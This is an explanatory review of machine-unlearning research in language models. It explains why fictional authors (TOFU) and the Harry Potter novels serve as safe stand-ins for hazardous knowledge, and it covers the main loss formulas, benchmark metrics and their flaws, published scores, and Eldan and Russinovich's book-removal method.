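# Fictional and Copyrighted Knowledge as Stand-ins for Hazardous Knowledge in Unlearning Research

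## What unlearning is and why it is tested on harmless knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. Its main uses in language models are deleting personal information, removing copyrighted text, and denying attackers help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. Weapons-relevant knowledge is difficult to experiment on openly, so much of what the field knows about unlearning comes from removing harmless stand-ins, such as the life of an invented novelist or the plot of the Harry Potter books.

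### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a network of numerical settings, called weights, that turns text into a probability for every possible next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the network predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly. Facts that a model acquires this way are called pretrained knowledge. Nobody enters them one by one, and the finished network has no index where an engineer could look up a fact and delete it.

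Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, shorter than the original training and on a narrower dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job, but it can also teach the model new facts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model Llama-2-7B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Injected knowledge means facts that an experimenter teaches to an already trained model, usually to remove them again.

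### The parts of an unlearning experiment

Every experiment starts from an original model, which has the unwanted knowledge. The experimenter assembles a forget set, meaning the texts or questions that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. An algorithm then adjusts the original model, and the result is the unlearned model. The ideal standard for judging it is a retrained reference model, one that went through the same training without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the aim as

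$$p_u=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} D(p,\,p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution of answers that the retrained reference model gives, $\mathcal{P}$ is the range of answer distributions that the algorithm can reach, and $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions. The best unlearned model, $p_u$, is the one in $\mathcal{P}$ that behaves most like a model that never saw the forget set.

This definition rules out trivial solutions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. That model reveals nothing from the forget set, but it is useless for any other purpose. When a model loses knowledge it was meant to keep, the loss is called collateral damage, and the amount lost at a given level of forgetting is the retention cost.

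The measured damage to knowledge the model should retain depends on which questions the experimenter asks. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, separate a "neighbor set", close in meaning to the forget set, from a "world set" of general knowledge. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tested the effects of unlearning Wikipedia passages with a simple method called gradient ascent (explained below). Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose about fivefold on the targeted passages, 3.5-fold on other passages from the same subject area and 2.3-fold on unrelated subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. A test limited to unrelated subjects would have detected some of the unintended damage but missed the greater damage within the same subject area.

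### Five standard methods

Most methods adjust the weights, written $\theta$, so as to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model loses the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse, or merely different, on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model, which stays frozen. $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets. The ordinary prediction loss, $\ell=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows without limit as the probability of that answer shrinks.

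Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It pushes the prediction loss on the forget set up instead of down, and has no retain term:

$$L_{\text{GA}}=-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell]$$

Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, so that each update also trains the model on what it should keep:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell]+\mathbb{E}_R[\ell]$$

KL minimisation ties the model to its own earlier behaviour on the retain set, whether or not that behaviour was correct. Its retain term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

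$$L_{\text{KL}}=-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell]+\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

All of these formulas contain the term $-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell]$, which has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone soon drives a model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. They attribute this to forget-set examples, which keep changing the weights just as strongly after the model has forgotten them.

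Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their remedy. It replaces the unbounded term with one that cannot fall below zero, and experimenters commonly add a retain term to it:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Differentiating shows why this is gentler. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, each example's gradient is the one it would have under gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r=1$ and the factor is 1. With $\beta=1$, the factor falls to about 0.02 when an answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and the method approaches gradient ascent.

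Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the network's activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces while processing a text. It pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and holds those on retain-set text where they were. In the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_F\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$$

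where $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the activations of the current and the original model, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far along it to push, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\lambda$. The choice of $c$ matters: the analysis in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that it should exceed the usual size of the activations on forget-set text.

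Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and related methods, such as NPO, as attempts at removal. They class RMU as suppression, meaning the knowledge may remain in the weights even though the model behaves as if it were gone. They say many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice. They think suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but a legal duty to delete personal data may require more.

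### Three senses of entanglement

The retain term can protect only knowledge that an update can leave unchanged. Entanglement is the degree to which the knowledge to be removed shares facts, skills or internal structure with the knowledge that should stay. Papers on unlearning use the word in all three senses.

A model that has unlearned a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) collects the chains of facts that support each target fact. It counts a chain as broken once the model gets at least one link wrong or answers that it does not know. Breaking every chain means removing some supporting facts, which a user may want to keep. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores each fact by its connections to other facts. Before any unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

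Skills are harder to specify because no particular sentence contains them. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and benign tasks in the same science share vocabulary and reasoning steps. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) adds that they share causal structure. Because of such overlap, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) predicts that safe microbiology will be harder to preserve than general history when the unlearning target is biological weapons.

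The remaining sense concerns the network itself. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measures how much the forget and retain examples mix in a model's embedding space, the numerical coordinates in which the network represents its inputs. Two models can differ in this even when they learned the same material. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses this by keeping the data and algorithms fixed and varying only the model.

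Suppose a model is meant to forget an invented novelist's birthplace. A few other facts, such as the novelist's nationality or native language, may hint at the answer, but the birthplace implies nothing about any other author, and no useful skill depends on it. The model still likely uses some of the same internal structure for all the invented authors, since it learned them together and in the same format.

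Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists work on them as dual-use knowledge, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Gene therapy depends on this knowledge, and an attacker could misuse it. Much of what a person needs to know to use viral vectors is ordinary virology and cell biology. Planning such an experiment and finding out why it failed take the same skill in a hospital laboratory as anywhere else. A model would probably represent the medical and harmful uses with much of the same internal structure, though only measurement can show how much.

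### Why researchers use stand-ins

A thorough test of weapons knowledge would help attackers if it were published. For this reason, Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from questions that are close to sensitive knowledge but don't contain it. They still judged 122 biosecurity questions too sensitive and left them out of the public release. Companies and governments often keep their tests private instead, but then outside researchers have no common material for comparing methods.

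Researchers also cannot say exactly which training documents a piece of real knowledge came from. Pretraining collections run to trillions of words and word fragments, and Qiu and colleagues note that the developers of many leading models do not publish theirs. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the target knowledge. If unlearning then fails, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the algorithm was weak or the forget set was incomplete. A model's knowledge of an invented author comes only from the fine-tuning data, and the experimenter has every question in it.

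Retraining a reference model is also expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a strict test would need a new pretraining run for every forget set. TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this expense because its reference model starts from the same pretrained model and repeats only the fine-tuning, without the authors in the forget set. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. They call this reference model a "retain model" to distinguish it from one retrained from scratch.

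Not every stand-in solves all of this. Material about Harry Potter is safe to publish, but in pretraining a model may have learned the story from fan encyclopaedias and blogs as well as the novels, and Qiu and colleagues ask whether the forget set should cover those too. Building a true reference model would again require pretraining from scratch.

### From privacy tests to evidence about hazards

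Most stand-in tests come from work on privacy or copyright, and their designers were not trying to imitate a weapons expert's knowledge. Maini and colleagues were thinking of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and invokes the legal "Right to be Forgotten". MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) deals with copyrighted material, using BBC News articles and the text of the Harry Potter books. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they wrote that nobody had yet proven that methods for erasing broader concepts, such as fictional universes, could remove the scientific knowledge that enables misuse.

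Later papers mixed the purposes. Zhang and colleagues cite leaked social security numbers, the Harry Potter novels and help with biological weapons as reasons for unlearning, but they test NPO on language models only with TOFU. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, brought TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software framework, partly because methods tended to be tested only on the benchmark they were introduced with. RMU, for example, was at first tested only on WMDP. By September 2026, *K-Bench* (2026) described these three as the dominant benchmarks in the field. Method papers now report results on more than one of them. *ICCU* (2026) uses TOFU and WMDP, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) use MUSE and WMDP.

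Testing on several benchmarks is good practice because it shows that a method does not depend on the quirks of one. But readers can easily mistake the scores for measures of a single general ability to unlearn, and count success on novels as evidence of success on pathogens. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, the WMDP score counts correct multiple-choice answers from a model called Zephyr-7B, while the Harry Potter score measures how much the wording of a different model, ICLM-7B, overlaps with the reference text.

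### Invented or real, injected or pretrained

Unlearning targets differ in two ways that are easy to confuse: whether someone invented the content for the test, and whether the model learned it in fine-tuning or pretraining. Su and colleagues call removing content learned in fine-tuning "fine-tuning-then-unlearning" and removing content learned in pretraining "direct unlearning". Qiu and colleagues call content "real" if its source exists outside the experiment, so the Harry Potter books count as real even though they are fiction.

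| | Injected by fine-tuning | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Invented for the test | TOFU; PISTOL (invented entities with relationships between them) | No example among the 18 benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues compare |
| Real | MUSE (news articles and novels) | WMDP; RWKU (facts about 200 celebrities); Harry Potter in an off-the-shelf model |

The cell is empty because a model cannot learn about an invented person in pretraining unless someone puts that person into the pretraining data. Six of those 18 benchmarks contain invented content, and all six inject it. Sources disagree about the Harry Potter entry. Dorna and colleagues say that the original experiment on the books worked directly on an off-the-shelf model, while Qiu and colleagues mark it as requiring fine-tuning. They may disagree because the removal method itself fine-tunes a helper model on the books.

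TOFU and WMDP are in opposite corners of the table, so comparing them is a poor way to find out why a method's results differ. They also differ in how separable the forget set is from the retain set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rates the forget set as fully separable in TOFU, partly separable in RWKU and not separable in WMDP. If a method does well on TOFU and badly on WMDP, the reason could be that invented authors have few links to other knowledge, that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove, or that the hazardous subject overlaps with ordinary science. MUSE and RWKU are more useful for distinguishing between these explanations, because MUSE has real content that the experimenter injected and RWKU has real, harmless content learned in pretraining.

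## The case for invented people and facts

To tell whether a model has forgotten something, a researcher has to know how it would behave if it had never learned it. Maini and colleagues made that comparison practical by inventing 200 fictional authors for TOFU. A model can learn about these authors only from the fine-tuning data, so producing a reference model that never learned the facts to be forgotten takes only another round of fine-tuning.

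Raw scores are hard to interpret without such a reference. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a reference model from Llama-3.1-8B without data on ten of the authors. Given questions about those ten and the beginning of each correct answer, the model still predicted 61% of the next tokens (words or word fragments) correctly, presumably because much of an answer repeats the question or follows from ordinary grammar. An unlearned model that also scores 61% may have forgotten everything it should, and a score near zero would be a sign of damage.

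A matched pair of models also helps show where a fact is stored in the network. Kim and colleagues copied the fully trained model's activations, at one layer and one position in the text, into the reference model, which then completed the prediction. Its accuracy rose to 100%. The reference model's later layers had never been trained on facts about the invented authors, so the copied activations must already have contained the answer. This experiment needs two models that differ only in whether they were trained on certain facts, and inventing the facts is the easiest way to get such a pair.

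### How TOFU's authors were made

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies. Their first attempt used a loose prompt to produce 50 invented authors, most of whom were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975. These invented authors had similar university educations and wrote in a "magical" style, and most of their titles used words such as "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". These clichés are a problem because a model could guess them from its pretraining, making pretraining a second source of the supposedly new knowledge.

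For the final version, the team set each author's attributes in advance, including place and date of birth, gender, genre and parents' occupations, and took keywords for the book titles from a catalogue of real books. GPT-4 then made up a name to fit the birthplace, gender and birth year, added an award, and wrote 20 questions with detailed answers for each author. Every question had to contain the author's full name. This produced 4,000 question-answer pairs.

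Some of the invented content may still be guessable. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) warns that information leaking in through GPT-4's text could keep an unlearned model from matching the reference model perfectly. But the reference model can make the same guesses, so comparing the two corrects for at least part of the problem.

The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs for five passes, training it only on the answers. The model must then forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people), depending on the version of the unlearning task. The rest form the retain set. Maini and colleagues also allow the computation used for unlearning to grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. They reason that a company with a huge training collection will receive deletion requests that cover a tiny part of it.

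Three tests measure what the model has kept, at growing distance from the forget set:

- questions about the other invented authors, who came from the same fine-tuning data;
- questions about real authors, whom the model learned about in pretraining;
- questions about general facts of the world.

Each test produces three numbers: the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and a measure of how much more probable that answer is than wrong ones. TOFU's "model utility" is the harmonic mean of all nine numbers, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

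### Measuring forgetting against the reference model

A model can avoid giving the right answer while still finding it far more likely than the alternatives. To detect this, Maini and colleagues use the truth ratio. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde a$, and five wrong answers in a similar form, $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$. The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

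where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent corrects for length, since a long answer would otherwise look improbable just because it has more tokens. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually likely.

Suppose the paraphrased answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.54. Their product is 0.216, and its cube root is 0.6. The five wrong answers, after the same correction for length, score 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.12. The truth ratio is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, which means the correct answer scores five times as high as the average wrong one. If after unlearning the correct answer scores 0.30 and the wrong ones average 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.9, and the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the average wrong one.

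One ratio means little, because a model that never saw an author may still favour the right answer by luck. The experimenter therefore calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model, and compares the two collections of numbers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

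$$D=\sup_x\,|F_U(x)-F_R(x)|$$

Here $F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ are the shares of questions on which the unlearned model and the reference model have a truth ratio of at most $x$. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference between the models, and a high value means that the test did not detect one.

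Maini and colleagues checked that the measure works as intended. They compared reference models trained on 90, 95 and 99% of the invented authors with one another on forget-set questions and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a reference model with one trained on all the authors, with no unlearning.

Forget quality still needs careful reading, because a test with more questions detects smaller differences. By the formula in the TOFU paper, a gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds about 0.30 on the 1% task (40 questions), 0.14 on the 5% task (200 questions), or 0.10 on the 10% task (400 questions). The same leftover difference can pass on the smallest task and fail on the largest, so a lower score on the 10% task does not prove that the model remembers more about each author.

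A ruined model can also pass the forget quality test. If it produces random words, it may assign right and wrong answers about the same tiny probability, and its truth ratios may then look like those of the reference model. Maini and colleagues point this out, which is why they always report forget quality together with model utility.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods in 2024, and none unlearned effectively. Three were gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation. The fourth trained the model to reply to forget-set questions with phrases such as "I don't know". On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, utility looked stable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. Doubling the number of passes with the smaller model Phi-1.5 did not help. On the larger tasks, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were unusable. Some began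 to produce gibberish after two passes, and one answer about an author's career ended in "running running running".

The smallest task did not stay difficult for long. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on it. In 2026, Kim and colleagues ran five existing methods and their own on all three tasks. Their method, TULIP, estimates for each question the layer at which the answer has formed, and removes the signal for the answer there. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the original model, and LUNAR steers activations towards those that produce refusals. These are the average forget-quality scores over three runs with Llama-3.1-8B:

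| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

TULIP also kept its overlap score on the retention tests at 0.94 or higher. With this model, TULIP passes TOFU's test even with 20 authors to forget, which none of the four methods in the original TOFU paper did without ruining the model. The results are not stable, though. On the 10% task, TULIP scored 0.51 with a 1-billion-parameter model but only 0.16 with a 3-billion-parameter one, where LUNAR scored 0.37. Gradient difference scored 0.70 on the 1% task, although Maini and colleagues never got it above 0.01. The base model and the tuning may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

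Several recent papers measure forgetting without the reference model and so lose TOFU's main advantage. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text, which weakens its recall of facts. On the 10% task, their best version scored 78.7 out of 100 on what they call "forget efficacy", while utility fell only from 75.9 to 73.8. Forget efficacy rises as the model's answers overlap less with the correct ones and as the model assigns the correct answers less probability, but no score marks the point at which a model has forgotten enough.

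Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using a forgetting score where higher means less knowledge. The reference model, which never learned the facts, scored only 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97, far above that target, and its privacy score was close to zero because an attacker could easily tell that the model responded differently to questions about TOFU's fictional authors. SimNPO ranked first, scoring 0.32 for forgetting and 0.63 for privacy with no loss of utility.

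### A private person, chosen for being easy to separate

TOFU was designed with private people in mind, such as someone who appears in a single article. It questions whether it makes sense to forget a former president or a pop star, who appears in countless documents and is in the public eye anyway. The paper expects people to use the right to be forgotten for documents that are rare in the training data. It sees reason for optimism that if someone appears only a few times, a developer can remove the facts without harming the model in general.

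The invented authors are therefore deliberately isolated. Maini and colleagues also list using fine-tuned knowledge as a limitation "by design", because it let them control what the model had seen and made experiments require little compute. (Whether such knowledge is easier to remove than pretrained knowledge is a separate question.) Their choice is reasonable for deletion requests from private people. By the same reasoning, though, knowledge spread across thousands of textbooks and papers should be much harder to remove cleanly, and TOFU makes no claim about that case.

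TOFU also leaves out part of the practical problem. It provides the exact forget set and a closely matching retain set, whereas a company would have to find both. It also requires the model to forget everything about a person, so it does not test whether the model can forget one fact about someone and keep the rest.

### Forgotten and retained authors come from one template

TOFU probably still involves some entanglement. GPT-4 invented all the authors from one prompt with the same list of attributes, so the network likely represents the authors to be forgotten in much the same way as the ones to be kept.

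Ren and colleagues say that TOFU's new knowledge has little entanglement with real data. Maini and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this. When they applied gradient difference to the 5% task, scores fell sharply on both the forget set and the other invented authors. Scores on real authors fell less, and those on world facts hardly changed.

In one respect the shared template makes TOFU harder. A method has to separate facts that have the same form and differ only in names and details. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, show the difficulty in algebra. Their method protects the retain set by allowing changes only in directions that its activations hardly use. Let $N$ be the projection onto those directions, $H_F$ the matrix of activations on the forget set, and $E$ the change to the model. The method requires $E=EN$, so the effect on the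 forget set is

$$EH_F=E\,N H_F$$

If $NH_F=0$, the activations on the forget set have no part outside the protected space, so no permitted change can affect them. The more similar the network's representations of the two groups of authors are, the closer the method comes to this limit.

The template makes TOFU easier in another respect. Gradient ascent affects the ordinary words around a fact as well as the words that carry it, so it also damages the model's handling of phrases such as "Who is the author of". A retain set with the same sentence patterns repairs this damage during training. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept more of their abilities when the forget and retain sets had similar sentence structure. They call TOFU's matched retain set unrealistic because a developer does not know in advance what users will want to delete.

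The template also gives researchers a control group, because they can generate more authors that no model has seen. Dorna and colleagues did this with the same version of GPT-4 and the same prompts, to test whether an attacker could tell forgotten authors from unseen ones. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared activations for forgotten, retained and never-seen authors. A model that had truly forgotten some authors should treat them like ones it had never seen. Instead, the model had learned to single out the forgotten authors, whose activations formed a distant cluster after unlearning, while those for retained and never-seen authors still lay close together.

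If a forgotten author's name triggers bad answers, mentioning it in ordinary use can also worsen the model's answers to other questions. *BLUR* (2025) tested this on TOFU by combining questions about forgotten and retained authors. With a model unlearned by KL minimisation, overlap with the correct answer about the retained author fell from 0.59 to 0.38. TOFU's standard tests would miss this because they cover the two groups separately.

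### Scores on questions from the training data

TOFU has a simpler flaw, which is that it scores the model on the same questions it saw in training. The truth ratio uses paraphrased answers, but the questions keep their original wording, so a method can score well by suppressing the answer to one particular wording of each question. Ren and colleagues report that one model, after unlearning by gradient ascent, made up an answer to the full question but answered correctly when given only part of it.

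Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrased questions because of worries about inflated scores. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of rephrasing the questions on the 5% task. NPO's forget quality fell from 0.24 to 0.06, while TULIP's fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Some methods evidently depend on the wording much more than others, and the standard test does not distinguish between them.

The retention scores have a similar problem. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) found that models unlearned with NPO and a method called UNDIAL had higher utility scores than the original model. The scores rose because both methods train on the retain set during unlearning, and TOFU uses the same set to measure utility. The researchers therefore capped utility at 100% of the original model's in their main comparison.

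Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, see this as a general weakness of unlearning benchmarks, because without a hidden set of questions, researchers end up fitting their methods to the test. TOFU's popularity adds to the risk. In their survey of 72 papers from 2024, 31% used TOFU or WMDP, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

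### Newer invented data, with faces and with links

MLLMU-Bench, FIUBench and CLEAR extend the approach to models that take images as well as text by pairing invented personal profiles with computer-generated faces. CLEAR gives faces to TOFU's fictional authors. Testers can ask about a person by name or by picture to check whether knowledge that seems gone in one form survives in the other.

With invented data, the experimenter can also link what the model should forget to what it should keep. PISTOL, for example, consists of 400 questions about 20 contracts among 24 invented entities, mostly companies. Kim and colleagues had models forget one sales contract, although both companies in it also appear in other contracts that the models should remember. With Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.00 for NPO, 0.01 for RMU and 0.80 for TULIP. The results again depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B,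 plain gradient difference and TULIP both scored 0.75.

Shkabrii and colleagues tested unlearning when the facts to forget and the facts to keep are about the same people. They taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their majors. There were eight possible occupations, so a model that had forgotten them should be right 12.5% of the time. RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to that level, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%, and further tuning did not close the gap. Their own method, PINT, makes the model's activations statistically independent of the words it should forget, whereas RMU pushes all the activations towards one point. With PINT, the model forgot the occupations about as well and still got 97% of the majors right.

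## The case for copyrighted fiction

Knowledge of Harry Potter resembles what a developer would want to remove in practice more than knowledge of TOFU's invented authors does. Models learn the story in pretraining, from many kinds of text, and can recall it in detail. The facts also depend on one another, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* used the series to map these dependencies.

Novels are also convenient because anyone who has read them can tell whether a model can still reproduce their content, and researchers can publish every prompt, answer and failure without helping an attacker. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) took advantage of this by releasing their unlearned model and inviting the public to look for any remaining knowledge of the books. Several researchers did, so the experiment's failures are unusually well documented.

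### How Eldan and Russinovich removed the books

Fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7B to remove the books took about one GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for one hour), compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model.

Eldan and Russinovich decided against gradient ascent, partly because it makes the model worse at completing ordinary phrases such as "my name is". It can also replace one name from the books with another. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" would make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

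The model therefore needs a plausible alternative to learn in place of each word that reveals knowledge of the books. Eldan and Russinovich used what a model never trained on the books would predict next. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it by combining two techniques.

One technique begins by training a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model turns to Harry Potter at the slightest hint. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt suggests the story. Words that score higher in the reinforced model than in the original are probably specific to the books, so the formula marks them down:

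$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "them" scores 7 and 6. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0. The score for "them" stays at 7, so "them" becomes the generic prediction. Without the ReLU, the score for "them" would rise to 12 because the extra training had made it less likely.

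The formula fails if the reinforced model has learned the plot well enough to predict a different character. Its score for "Hermione" may rise while its score for "Ron" falls, and the formula then gives "Ron" as the generic prediction. The formula also has little effect where the original model already gives a name such a high score that more training hardly changes it.

The other technique uses a dictionary of replacements. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the books and asked it to list expressions specific to them, with a replacement for each that would fit the same sentence. They collected about 1,500 of these, which they call anchor terms. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They then ran the original model on the translated text and recorded its prediction at every position.

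During fine-tuning, the model reads the original text and learns to continue it as it would have continued the translation. This weakens the link between Harry Potter and magic. Only teaching the model to treat "Harry" as "Jon" would not remove anything, because a user could swap the names back. The method could also teach the model to write that Harry introduced himself as Jon. To limit such contradictions, the researchers left repeated anchor terms out of the loss and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared in the passage.

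If $x$ is the original passage and $\tilde x$ its translation, the two techniques combine as

$$v_{\text{generic}}(x)=v_{\text{baseline}}(\tilde x)-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}(x)-v_{\text{baseline}}(\tilde x)\big)$$

The token with the highest generic score becomes the training label. In one passage, "Jack" replaces "Harry" as the label, and "gaze" replaces "wands". The training text was the novels (2.1 million tokens) and a million tokens of synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. Fine-tuning needed about 150 steps.

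### "Harry Potter studies" and the benchmark scores

The prompt "Harry Potter studies" shows the change step by step. A model that had never heard of Harry Potter might continue with "art" or "at the local elementary school". Eldan and Russinovich published the probabilities of the next token during fine-tuning, including these:

| Next token | Before | 20 steps | 60 steps | 100 steps | 120 steps |
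|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Div | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Def | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.574 |
| law | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.027 |

"Div" and "Def" are presumably the beginnings of "Divination" and "Defence Against the Dark Arts", two subjects taught at Harry's school. Both disappear within 20 steps, while the ordinary word "magic" remains almost as likely as before.

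A broader measure used GPT-4 to write 300 prompts based on random passages and grade the model's completions. A detail unique to the books received full credit, and a typical theme such as wizardry received one-fifth credit if the prompt had not suggested it. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On a smaller set of 30 prompts, the average probability of tokens specific to the books fell from 0.244 to 0.006.

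General abilities declined only slightly. The benchmarks below cover school science, reading comprehension and common sense. The last column shows results for a model that Eldan and Russinovich trained with the dictionary alone and tuned to reach the same familiarity score.

| Benchmark | Before | After 120 steps | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
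| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

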